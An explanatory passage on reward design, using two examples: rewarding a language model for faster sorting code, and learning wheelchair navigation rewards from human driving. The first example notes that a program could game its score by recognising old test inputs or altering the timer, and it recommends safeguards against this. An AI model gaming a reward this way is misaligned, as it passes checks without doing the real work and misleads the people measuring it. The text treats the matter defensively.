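Suppose a company wants a language model to make its sorting programs faster. A test program can check whether each output is in order and contains the same items as the input, and it can measure the running time. The reward can be 0 for any wrong output and otherwise the speed relative to the old program. Demonstrations could help the model start, but matching them would limit it to the speed of existing programs. The company should generate new inputs for every test and keep the timer out of the model's reach, because a program could otherwise score well by recognising old inputs or changing the clock.

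The designer of an automated hospital wheelchair can write down the goal of arriving and a large penalty for collisions, but it is harder to specify how closely the wheelchair should pass a visitor or how long it should wait behind a slow walker. Experienced users can demonstrate this by driving. Copying their driving directly might be enough for one building, but the wheelchair has to work in others, so a hybrid of hand-written and learned rewards is the better choice. The designer can learn weights for distance to people, speed and sudden turns from recordings in several hospitals, then test the wheelchair in a hospital that supplied no recordings. If users drive slowly past rooms where patients are sleeping and the model has no feature for sleeping patients, it may learn to reward slow driving in every narrow corridor.
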